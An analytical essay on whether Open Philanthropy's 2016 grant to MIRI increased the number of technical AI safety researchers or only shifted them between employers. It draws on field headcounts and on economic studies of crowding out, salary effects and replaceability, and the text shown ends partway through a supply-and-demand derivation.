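# Growing the supply of technical AI risk researchers: does funding one organisation expand the field or redistribute talent?

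## The 2016 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the question it raised

Technical AI safety research is scientific, mathematical and engineering work meant to make advanced AI systems safe. AI policy shares that aim but is a different occupation. A donor who wants more technical research can fund a particular project or fund field-building, which is spending meant to increase the number or ability of the people who work on the problem. A grant to a research organisation may do some of both. How much it enlarges the field depends on whom the organisation hires with the money, since some recruits would have worked on the problem anyway for a different employer.

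In August 2016 the American funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and published a long explanation of its decision. It had serious doubts about MIRI's research. One reason it gave the grant anyway was that it believed the money would increase the supply of technical people interested in risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy didn't quantify this effect and spent only a few sentences on it. But funders could make the same claim about almost any similar grant, and ten years of later events make MIRI a useful case to examine.

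### The two organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, the original aim was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting such a system to pursue goals people would want it to have. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people concerned with existential risk. In 2013 it took its present name and moved to full-time technical research, under a programme called Agent Foundations that is closer to mathematical logic than to machine learning. The programme's questions include how a reasoner should assign probabilities to logical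 statements that would take too much computation to check, and how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, when it said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

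### A small grant despite the doubts

MIRI's research did not belong to any one academic subfield, and few people were clearly qualified to judge it, so Open Philanthropy organised its own review. MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous eighteen months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to help judge whether one more hire would contribute anything of value. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the review, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda behind the work.

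Reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The notable exception was a paper on automated theorem proving. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also doubted its relevance, especially if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy was not confident in this judgement of relevance. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI replied that two of the papers its reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to a stronger result it had not yet published, called logical induction, which is a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before there is a proof.

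Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Giving $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. That is $250,000 to $375,000 a year per additional researcher, without adjusting for people who would have entered the field anyway. Open Philanthropy had doubts about the research, so it gave $500,000 instead, which at the same rate would pay for one or two researchers for a year.

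Open Philanthropy had several reasons for making a grant. The reviewers might be wrong, and MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did. A newer machine-learning agenda might turn out better than the old one. MIRI's senior staff had also put a great deal of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy felt it owed them something for that. The argument about people was another reason, but Open Philanthropy did not say how much of the $500,000 it accounted for.

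### Three claims about people

Open Philanthropy made three separate claims under the heading "Increasing research supply and diversity": that MIRI increases the total number of technical researchers who think carefully about AI safety, that it generally does not take them from places where they would do more good, and that its unusual outlook widens the range of ideas in the field.

Open Philanthropy gave no direct evidence for the claim about numbers. It named no one who had entered the field because of a job at MIRI, and did not estimate how many would. Elsewhere it credited MIRI with inspiring or assisting other researchers who seemed to be doing useful work. This gives the claim some support, although MIRI could inspire people without hiring more staff. The claim is also in tension with the review. If the work of MIRI's newer staff had little value, adding one more such person is worth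 little for as long as that person stays with the same agenda. The argument therefore depends on the recruit possibly going on to do better work, at MIRI or elsewhere, which Open Philanthropy did not state explicitly.

The claim about where recruits come from is narrow, because the places Open Philanthropy had in mind were the top AI labs, roughly what people now call frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. It reasoned that safety research does best when closely coupled with cutting-edge work on AI capabilities, though it called this an intuition and noted that nobody yet knew what safety work the labs would produce. A researcher could leave a university safety group for MIRI without contradicting the claim, and the move might add nobody to the field.

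The claim was still plausible for MIRI. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in a September 2016 fundraising appeal that the institute avoided problems that academic and industry researchers were well placed to address. Open Philanthropy complained that only one recently hired staff member had much hands-on experience of machine learning. MIRI's logicians were therefore probably not about to join a leading AI lab.

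MIRI assigned an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents and was pessimistic about making safety measures robust. Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some people to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. If MIRI hired someone away from a conventional safety group that then left the post empty, the field would be no larger, but its mix of ideas would change, which is a gain if one accepts the general case for intellectual diversity.

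Open Philanthropy also saw a risk that the grant could put more researchers off the field. It believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It never weighed this potential loss against the expected gain, which was small, at one or two hires with the grant it made and four to six with the grant it declined. A handful of machine learning researchers staying away would be enough to cancel that gain. Both effects rest on the funder's impressions, and the loss is much harder to observe because people who decide against entering a field seldom leave a record of the decision.

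### When a hire adds a researcher

Whether a grant or programme increases the supply of researchers depends on what would have happened without it. A researcher is additional only if they would not otherwise be working on the problem and nobody else in the field would have filled their post equally well. A hire who looks like a clear gain can fail either condition.

Suppose MIRI uses its grant to hire Ruth, who is finishing a doctorate in logic. If she would otherwise have gone to work for a bank, the grant has brought her into the field. If she would otherwise have accepted an offer from a university group that works on AI safety, MIRI gains a researcher and the group loses one. Displacement is the part of an apparent gain that such a loss elsewhere offsets. It need not be complete. The university group may fill its vacancy with someone new to the problem, in which case the grant has still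 added a researcher to the field, but at an institution it did not fund.

Now suppose that Ruth really would have worked at the bank otherwise. MIRI held at least $2.4 million in reserve in 2016 and might have paid for the post without any grant. In that case it would have hired Tom, who had spent a year on similar questions under short contracts and was nearly as good. With the grant, MIRI offers a higher salary, Ruth applies and gets the job, and Tom goes back to ordinary programming. A count of newcomers would include Ruth, but the number of people working on the problem is the same as it would have been without the grant, and the research improves only by the difference between Ruth and Tom. If Tom had found another safety post that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field would have grown by one.

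Ruth might have tired of the bank and moved to AI safety two years later without the grant, in which case the grant added only two years of her work. She might also not have applied if the higher salary had meant little to her. Economists measure this response to pay as a supply elasticity, here the percentage by which the number of available researchers rises when pay rises by one per cent.

These tests are hard to apply to MIRI's staff. In September 2016 MIRI employed seven technical researchers. Over the previous year or so it had hired Andrew Critch, Scott Garrabrant and Ryan Carey, and two of its research associates, Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász, had agreed to become full-time. Associates already did research for MIRI under contract, so these two moves may well have increased the total hours of research but not the number of researchers. MIRI did not say what the three new hires would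 have done otherwise, or who else had wanted their jobs.

Money was not the only limit on hiring. MIRI expected to finish 2016 slightly under budget because it had taken on fewer new researchers than planned. It may have lacked good candidates or reached its absorption capacity, the number of newcomers it could employ and supervise well. In either case, a larger grant would have added researchers more slowly than the funder's figure of four to six implies.

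It was also unclear for a while whether the grant added to MIRI's total funding. With four days left in the autumn fundraiser, Soares reported that donors had given about $384,000, 35 to 60 per cent of what earlier campaigns had led him to expect. He said he would be concerned if donors were now leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy. A critic in the same discussion suspected that Open Philanthropy's harsh review had put donors off. The campaign missed its basic target by $160,000, but donors made up the shortfall in November and December, so any such effect on that year's hiring was probably slight.

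### The later grants

Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but it increased its support sooner. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to two changes. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed logical induction very favourably, whereas Open Philanthropy had previously been unable to find anyone of that standing who was comparably excited. Second, Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

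On balance, the opinions of Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. Its case for funding MIRI still rested partly on how much that research differed from other AI safety work. It did not repeat the argument that MIRI adds researchers, even though MIRI expected to spend most of the money on salaries.

A much smaller grant came closer to directly funding the entry of new researchers into the field. In June 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for stipends and guidance to programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. MIRI believed the stipends would make it easier for them to leave their jobs. Such a stipend is more likely than a salary to reach someone outside the field, though some recipients might have made the move on their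 savings.

Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI further general support in February 2019, and a top-up that November brought the award to $2,652,500 over two years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists MIRI's plans for the money, which included internships, workshops for computer scientists and a summer fellows programme. Fellowships in this field are paid programmes, lasting weeks or months, in which newcomers do research under a mentor. So part of the money went towards field-building. However, Open Philanthropy now published less of its reasoning. A committee set the amount by aggregating its members' judgements, and the funder said only that it saw the pros and cons much as before.

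In April 2020, Open Philanthropy repeated that formula for the largest grant, $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) expected this grant and the money still to come from the 2019 award to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. General support from 2016 to 2020 came to about $14.6 million. The only published argument that any of this funding would enlarge the field dates from the first grant, of $500,000.

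### MIRI leaves technical research

MIRI's team was at its largest in 2020, when its spending peaked at $7.7 million (MIRI, 2025). That December, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017, a more engineering-heavy programme than Agent Foundations, had "largely failed". MIRI scaled back, and by 2022 its spending had fallen to $5.4 million.

In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien, stressing that he was giving his own opinion, called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" at the time. He thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had yielded essentially nothing. As an employee, he is not a neutral judge. If he is right, though, MIRI's best technical work came from the agenda that reviewers had marked down in 2016, and its biggest team produced the least, which suggests that the number of researchers is not a reliable measure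 of research.

In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, but that the public and policymakers were more receptive to the danger than it had expected. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, dissented in a footnote. She considered research MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted organisations outside the AI labs to keep contributing to the field's knowledge. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 newsletter*, announced a new technical AI governance team, which had two members and planned to grow to between five and eight by the end of the year. The team would work on the technical side of regulation, which is closer to policy than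 to making AI systems safe.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored it from the start, but MIRI (2024) explained that both had grown more pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funding, but decided against both. The pessimism that Open Philanthropy had valued in 2016 as a contribution to the field's diversity eventually led MIRI to stop funding most of its technical research.

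Two researchers from the 2016 staff list, Garrabrant and Demski, were on that team. MIRI said the team's members would carry on as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, had not secured any funding, and mainly expected to continue with Agent Foundations research. He had opened an account for small monthly donations in the meantime.

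His persistence is consistent with two opposite accounts of what the original grants did. MIRI's salary may have drawn him into a subject that he then would not give up, in which case MIRI's donors made his later work possible. Or he may have cared enough about the subject to pursue it under almost any arrangement, in which case the grants made his work easier without adding him to the field. Some people also reached other organisations through MIRI without joining it. In 2021 and 2022 it often advised researchers and engineers who did not suit its narrow research niches to apply to Redwood Research, a newer AI safety group.

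By the end of 2025 MIRI described itself as having a communications team and a governance team, and mentioned only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its stated objective, according to its 2024 communications strategy, is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Donors have supported the change. MIRI reported $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), on top of the $3.4 million from its winter campaign. A gift to MIRI now pays mainly for advocacy and governance work, so the 2016 supply argument no longer applies to it in its original form.

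### Whether anyone checked

Nobody seems to have tested the supply claim afterwards, at least in public. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that to renew its support after two years, it would probably need to see a stronger case for the relevance of the Agent Foundations research, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or new positive impact of some other kind. New researchers could have counted as the third, but Open Philanthropy gave no count of them when it explained its 2017 and 2019 grants. It did follow up on a round of AI safety research grants administered by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, to which it had contributed $1,186,000 in 2015. It published an update on the results after the projects had run for a year and a half (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

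A proper test would have needed facts collected at the time of hiring, such as each recruit's other offers and who came second for the post. Counting alumni is not enough, because a placement rate, the share of a programme's alumni who go on to work in the field, includes people who would have done so without the programme. For the summer fellows, it would have been more informative to also follow the applicants who scored just below the cutoff and see how many entered the field anyway.

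The closest thing to a later check is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. It asked about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future, what had drawn them in and what had helped them have more impact. MIRI was one of the organisations covered, and leaders of those organisations advised on the design. The questionnaire was unusually thorough and took perhaps three hours to complete. The answers are evidence of whether respondents would have entered the field anyway, although people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. They are not evidence of who else would have filled a respondent's post. The survey was also by invitation, and most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already knew. A machine learning researcher who had come across MIRI's ideas in 2015, disliked the tone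 and gone back to other work is unlikely to have received one.

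## How many technical AI safety researchers there are

In September 2016, MIRI had a technical staff of seven, so four to six new hires would have enlarged it by more than half. How much they would have enlarged the whole field depends on how many other people were already working in it, and nobody keeps an official count. Many technical AI safety researchers are doctoral students, or engineers at companies that mostly do something else. Estimating their number requires deciding who qualifies and then finding them.

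### A count built from a list of organisations

The most detailed public headcount is probably Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed about 70 organisations and research groups that do technical AI safety work, noted when each began, and estimated its size in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count part-time workers as fractions of a full-time worker. He found the organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool. He estimated their staff himself from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and called each final figure an intuitive guess.

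This gave 604 technical FTEs at organisations active in 2025, compared with his 2022 estimate of about 300. Roughly another 500 FTEs worked in policy, governance and advocacy in 2025. More than three-quarters of the technical groups have ten people or fewer, and the largest entry, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has 50.

McAleese then calculated a total for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve. In the best fit, technical FTEs grew by 21 per cent a year and the number of organisations by 24 per cent. At 21 per cent, the field doubles in a little over three and a half years.

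The totals for earlier years are much less reliable than the one for 2025. McAleese assumed that every organisation had been the same size since it began, and did not collect past staff numbers. His dataset therefore gives MIRI ten technical FTEs both in 2010, when it was mostly building communities, and in 2016, when it employed seven technical researchers. It gives Google DeepMind 30 from its first year. A commenter who had been around the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, while the dataset has roughly 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and said the assumption of constant size was the cause.

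Overcounting researchers in the early years makes later growth look slower. Adding up the organisations that existed in 2016 gives 108 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and growth from there to 604 in 2025 works out at about 21 per cent a year. An earlier model, in which each organisation started tiny and grew steadily, gave fewer than 50 FTEs for 2016 and a growth rate of 28 per cent. Starting from 50, the field would have had to grow by about 32 per cent a year to reach 604. If the 2025 total is roughly right, 21 per cent is probably too low.

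McAleese's method assumes that organisations never change size, so its estimate of the field can grow only when someone starts a new one. If a grant let MIRI hire five people, the method would add those five to MIRI's size in every year since 2000, and the curve would show no growth in the year of the grant.

The apparent doubling since 2022 is also hard to interpret because the two estimates counted researchers differently. In the 2025 table, the organisations that were active in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, well above the 300 he estimated at the time, so part of the increase comes from a longer list and a cruder model. But the 2022 estimate also included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and academics. The 2025 estimate has no such category, though it lists a couple of individuals separately. When MIRI's Agent Foundations team left in 2024, the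 active total fell by ten FTEs, even though the team's members planned to continue their research.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount for 2026. If the field has kept growing at 21 per cent a year since September 2025, when McAleese did his analysis, it now has about 750 technical FTEs by his definition. The *Methodology* of an annual review of technical AI safety research also puts growth at around 20 per cent a year, but gives no calculation. The same review collected about 800 links to research and other material in 2025, up from about 300 the year before. Its compilers said they had looked harder and the field had grown, but did not try to separate the two effects.

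### Who the count leaves out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people who work at AI safety organisations. Many academics do technical safety research, some of them more or less full-time, without calling themselves safety researchers or belonging to such an organisation. The researcher also said that the figure for the Center itself, ten FTEs, was far too low, and suggested 18. Some employees of safety organisations do other work, which inflates the count, but the researcher expected the omissions to outweigh this.

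McAleese accepted the main point. He replied that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field, and that his count would miss someone who spends half their time testing language models in general and half on new alignment methods. He considered adding a category for such people. His reply dealt better with these part-timers than with full-time researchers who don't use the label, who matter more for a count of FTEs.

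The same critic noticed that Chinese groups were missing. The technical table has only one that is clearly Chinese, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. More than a year earlier, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI had identified 11 key research groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) and found that Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier model safety. If all 11 groups were the size of Yang's, which the table lists at ten FTEs, they would total 110 FTEs.

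Readers also thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were low, and McAleese conceded that they might be, since he had counted only teams that work on safety full-time. Outsiders have little data on this, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, also had to rely on a rough estimate.

Another commenter noted that McAleese's revisions had consistently raised his figures for past years. Perhaps he tends to discover people only after they have worked on safety for some time, in which case he has also missed many of today's researchers. The commenter thought the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to his longer list and partly to the assumption of constant size. The second reason has nothing to do with overlooked people, so the commenter's correction is probably too big, although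 some upward correction seems right.

### Counts on other definitions

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours argues in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that even 1,100, McAleese's total for technical and non-technical work together, might be an undercount, because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Its figure in January 2023 was 400 FTEs, which *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) had just raised from 300. The new estimate has no breakdown, but if a little over half of the few thousand do technical work, as in McAleese's figures, there are well over a thousand technical researchers.

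Counting papers suggests a much larger field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University trained a machine learning model to find articles on AI safety, security and related concerns in a database of hundreds of millions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312 per cent over the period, or about 33 per cent a year, but was still only about 2 per cent of AI research. The average of 7,500 articles a year is about 12 for every FTE in McAleese's 2025 count, so most of the authors must be people he did not include. In ETO's later data, for 2019 to 2024, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third in the world by number of articles, but neither is in McAleese's technical table.

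ETO deliberately used a very broad definition and warns that its model produces false positives. A funder concerned with catastrophic risk would probably disregard much of what ETO found.

Papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, give a narrower measure. A language model classified every paper by its title and abstract, and counted 9 as AI safety research in 2019 and 744 in 2025. That is an 83-fold rise, while the FTEs in McAleese's table rose about four and a half times, from 134 to 604. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a traceable link to a safety organisation or a funder of the field. At the 2026 conferences held so far, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had such a link. The search missed perhaps one in ten links, far too few to explain the change. Safety organisations are publishing more than they used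 to, but most of the growth now comes from people whom a count based on a list of such organisations would miss.

### Five researchers as a share of the field

Five researchers is the middle of the range for the larger grant that Open Philanthropy decided against in 2016. The share of the field they would have made up depends heavily on the estimate of the field's size.

| Estimate of the field | Technical FTEs | Five researchers as a share |
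|---|---|---|
| 2016, McAleese's 2025 dataset | 108 | 4.6% |
| 2016, his earlier model | under 50 | over 10% |
| 2025, his 2025 dataset | 604 | 0.8% |
| End of 2026, assuming 21% annual growth | about 750 | 0.7% |

By the dataset's figures, the same five people have gone from nearly 5 per cent of the field in 2016 to less than 1 per cent. The drop was probably steeper, because the 2016 figure of 108 researchers is almost certainly too high. The actual grant could cover one or two researchers, who would have made up 1 to 2 per cent of the field in 2016 if it had 108 people, or 2 to 4 per cent if it had 50.

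These are shares of posts, and some recruits may not be additional researchers. If only two of the five recruits were additional, the grant would have enlarged the field of 108 by just under 2 per cent.

80,000 Hours argues that each extra person can make a bigger difference when few others are working on a problem. By that reasoning, a grant that added five researchers to the field in 2016 was worth more than one that adds five now. Adding them may also have been harder then, because so few people had heard of the field.

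### What growth in the total leaves open

The effect of a grant that added five people to the field would not be detectable in these totals. A field of 604 that grows by 21 per cent a year gains about five people every two weeks, and errors in the count are larger than that. Correcting the entry for the Center for Human-Compatible AI would add eight FTEs. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, was first listed twice by mistake, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and now has a single entry of 30.

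Many things besides donor funding raise the number of researchers, so even perfect data on the total would not show whether that funding expanded the field. Public interest in AI surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and some of the people it reached would have looked for safety work whatever donors did. Companies and governments also hire safety staff for their own reasons. The 2025 total includes 40 FTEs at Anthropic, which did not exist in 2016, and 50 at the AI Security Institute, which the UK government set up in 2023. Some of the apparent growth, especially in counts of papers, may also be research that people were already doing and have since begun to call safety.

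The rise in the total doesn't show that a particular grant mattered, because one would expect a rise either way. A total that stayed near 50 would have been more informative, because it would have been hard to believe that ten years of grants had brought in hundreds of people.

Suppose that MIRI's grants paid for five recruits who are still in the field, and that the true total in 2025 was exactly 604. If all five would otherwise have gone to work for banks, the total without the grants might have been 599. Suppose instead that they would have joined university safety groups. The total without the grants would then have been 599 if those groups hired five newcomers in their place, even though MIRI's own recruits were not new to the problem, and 604 if the groups left the posts empty. It could have been higher than 604 if MIRI's manner did put machine learning researchers off, as Open Philanthropy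 feared, or much lower if one of the five went on to start an organisation that employs thirty people.

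## From a grant to a filled post: other donors, pay and replacement hires

In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated that $1.5 million a year would let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. The whole field would have gained that many only if MIRI's other donors kept giving as before, the money went into extra posts instead of higher pay, and any safety organisation that lost someone to MIRI filled the gap with someone new to the field. Nobody seems to have measured how far these conditions hold in AI safety, but economists have studied some of them in charities and other sciences.

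### Whether other donors give less

A charity's other income can fall after a grant because donors decide it no longer needs them, or because the charity does less fundraising. Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, separated these two effects using records of more than 8,000 charities. They found that government grants crowded out other giving by about 72 per cent, mainly because the charities reduced their fundraising.

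Charities that win grants may differ from those that don't, which makes such estimates hard to trust. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, dealt with this by comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants to a single programme that distributed UK National Lottery money. They matched 5,071 applications from 2002 to 2005, about 61 per cent of them successful, to the charities' reported annual incomes. Assessors scored the applications on seven criteria, but committees made the final decisions and sometimes funded an application over a higher-scoring one. The competition an application faced also varied from meeting to meeting. It is therefore reasonable to compare winners and losers with similar scores, and their incomes had been growing at about the same rate before the decisions.

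Winning a grant raised a charity's total income by just over 20 per cent on average in the following years. For charities with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, each pound of grant added £1.01 to total income over five years, so other donors gave neither more nor less. For those with incomes of £100,000 to £1 million, each pound added £1.64, which suggests, on weak evidence, that the grants attracted other money. The closest comparison was among medium-sized charities whose scores could have led to either a grant or a rejection at the same meeting. For them, each pound of grant added only 48 pence in the first three years. It added £1.11 over five years, with a wide margin of error.

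MIRI, with a budget of about $2 million in 2016, was bigger than the charities in either group. For charities with incomes of £1 million to £5 million, Andreoni and colleagues estimated that income rose by about 4 per cent, which they could not distinguish from zero. This isn't evidence of crowding out, because the typical grant to such a charity was only about 8 per cent of its annual income and could be spread over three years, so even a full pound-for-pound rise in income would have been hard to detect. MIRI's $500,000 grant was much larger relative to its size, at 25 to 31 per cent of what it expected to raise from everyone else that year.

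The lottery also mostly funded specific new projects, and charities might not have sought money for these elsewhere. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI general support, which can more easily replace other gifts. Andreoni and colleagues mention evidence that foundations give less to a charity after it receives a government grant, perhaps because foundations are better informed than individual donors. AI safety has a few large funders who can easily find out about one another's grants, so they may well respond the same way.

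MIRI's accounts show no sign that the grant completely crowded out other donors. MIRI raised $2,285,200 in 2016 including the grant, compared with $1,584,109 in 2015. Other donors therefore gave about $1,785,000, 13 per cent more than the year before and within the range MIRI had forecast. They might have given even more without the grant, since interest in AI risk was growing. A single donor also gave $300,000 of the total. Two Open Philanthropy staff members recommended MIRI to individual donors that winter, which probably countered any impression that the funder had taken over responsibility for MIRI.

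The larger grant that Open Philanthropy declined to make might have had a different effect. Soares told the funder that he would spend no additional time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. An extra $1.5 million a year would have brought MIRI's income to that level, but not its reserves. MIRI had already cut its fundraisers from two a year to one as an experiment in spending less time on them, according to its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016). It did not link this decision to the grant, but Andreoni and Payne found that grants reduce other income mainly because recipients do less fundraising.

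A donor who thinks MIRI now has enough money may give to another safety group instead, in which case the grant still leads to a new post, but at that other group. Open Philanthropy, too, might have spent its $500,000 on a different safety group if it had turned MIRI down. The grant's effect on the size of the field therefore depends on how much it adds to the total that all donors spend on safety research.

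### Posts or pay

Suppose that the total does rise. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, points out that if people are the only cost, spending on research equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay:

E = N × w

A rise in spending, E, can increase the number of researchers, N, their pay, w, or both. Romer criticised American tax credits and grants for companies that do research, which raise demand for scientists without training any. A single company can use its grant to hire more scientists, but if the total number of scientists is fixed, the extra money across all companies only raises salaries.

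Romer distinguishes this from the more familiar worry that a subsidy replaces money a company would have spent anyway. He cites Scott Wallsten's study of a US programme for small firms, in which the grants seemed to replace other funds and add little or nothing to total research spending. Even a subsidy that does raise total spending can fail to produce more research if all the extra money goes into pay.

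Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found evidence that much government research spending benefits scientists and engineers through higher pay. He compared changes in US government research spending with survey data on their pay. Federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of GDP from 1980 to 1984, during a defence build-up. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how effective such spending is may be 30 to 50 per cent too high because they ignore its effect on pay. Employers who received no federal money also had to pay more, so the government's spending displaced some private research.

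Romer calls these data crude. During the build-up, the government was also buying more aircraft and weapons, which would have raised engineers' pay even without new research money. Four years is also too short for a school-leaver who hears about higher salaries to finish a doctorate. The study is good evidence that much of a sudden increase in funding can go to higher pay, but weak evidence about what happens over ten or twenty years.

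Newer work on long-run effects is more favourable to public funding. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined all significant changes in research budgets at five US federal agencies since the Second World War. Increases in nondefence research spending eventually led to more innovation and higher productivity in business, with an implied return of 140 to 210 per cent. Returns this high would be hard to explain if the money had only raised scientists' pay, but they do not show how many people did the research. The result also covers only nondefence spending, whereas Goolsbee found particularly strong effects on pay in defence-related occupations.

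How much of a grant goes into pay depends on how easily new people can enter the occupation. Romer thought American universities made entry difficult. His research assistant contacted 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering as a prospective student, and none disclosed what its graduates earned, whereas seven of ten business schools included salaries in their application packets. Students can't respond to a rise in pay that they don't know about. Foreign students nevertheless responded strongly when universities expanded their doctoral programmes. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates awarded each year in natural sciences and engineering rose from about 8,000 to about 10,000 for US citizens and doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 for noncitizens.

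AI safety can recruit from many countries and from nearby occupations such as programming, so its supply of researchers is probably more responsive to pay than the supply of American physicists was in 1980. Some of its costs are also for things other than salaries, such as computing power, which can help a group do more research with the same staff but doesn't add researchers.

Even if the number of researchers were fixed, a grant could do good by moving them to better projects. Romer considers this defence of subsidies and notes that even their strongest supporters hesitate to claim that the government allocates researchers better than the market. Open Philanthropy could hardly have used this defence, because it had doubts about MIRI's research. Its case for the grant depended on bringing in new people.

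### The vacancy a hire leaves behind

A similar problem in the ethics of career choice is called replaceability. 80,000 Hours used to illustrate it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved most of the same patients, so the surgeon makes less difference than the 100 operations suggest.

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) argued against the conclusion, which some readers had drawn, that taking a job at a good charity achieves almost nothing because somebody else would do it otherwise. The employer may be unable to find anyone else at the same salary. Even if it can, its first choice will tend to be better than the runner-up, sometimes by a lot, and the runner-up is then free to do something useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours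 apologised for having sometimes presented the argument too simply, which may have put people off working for high-impact organisations. It still thought people should compare what happens if they take a job with what happens if they don't. But if a job's apparent impact is large, the difference they make by taking it is still large even if it is, for example, half of that impact.

A donor who pays for a new post mainly needs to know whether the recruit can be replaced in the job they leave. That can depend on employers several steps away. If MIRI hires from a university safety group, the group may hire from a small nonprofit, and the nonprofit from a bank. Three people have then changed jobs and the field has grown by one. But if the nonprofit can't find anyone at a salary it can afford, its post stays empty and the field hasn't grown.

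To tell whether a grant expanded the field or redistributed talent, one would have to follow the vacancies from one employer to the next until a newcomer to the field filled the last one or the employer stopped trying to fill it.

### The share of new posts that adds a researcher

Supply and demand give a rough estimate of how often these chains end with a newcomer. Suppose that the field has N researchers of equal ability on equal pay, and that a grant creates G new posts, far fewer than N. To fill them, MIRI has to offer slightly more than the going rate, and other employers have to match it, so pay rises across the field by a small fraction, p.

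The rise in pay has two effects. It attracts newcomers, and the supply elasticity, e_s, determines how many: N × e_s × p. It also leads other employers to give up some of their posts. Write e_d for the size of their demand elasticity, which is the percentage by which they reduce their staff when pay rises by one per cent. They give up N × e_d × p posts. Pay stops rising once the newcomers and the people released by other employers are together enough to fill the new posts:

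G = N × e_s × p + N × e_d × p

Solving this for p gives G / (N × (e_s + e_d)). The number of newcomers, N × e_s × p, is therefore

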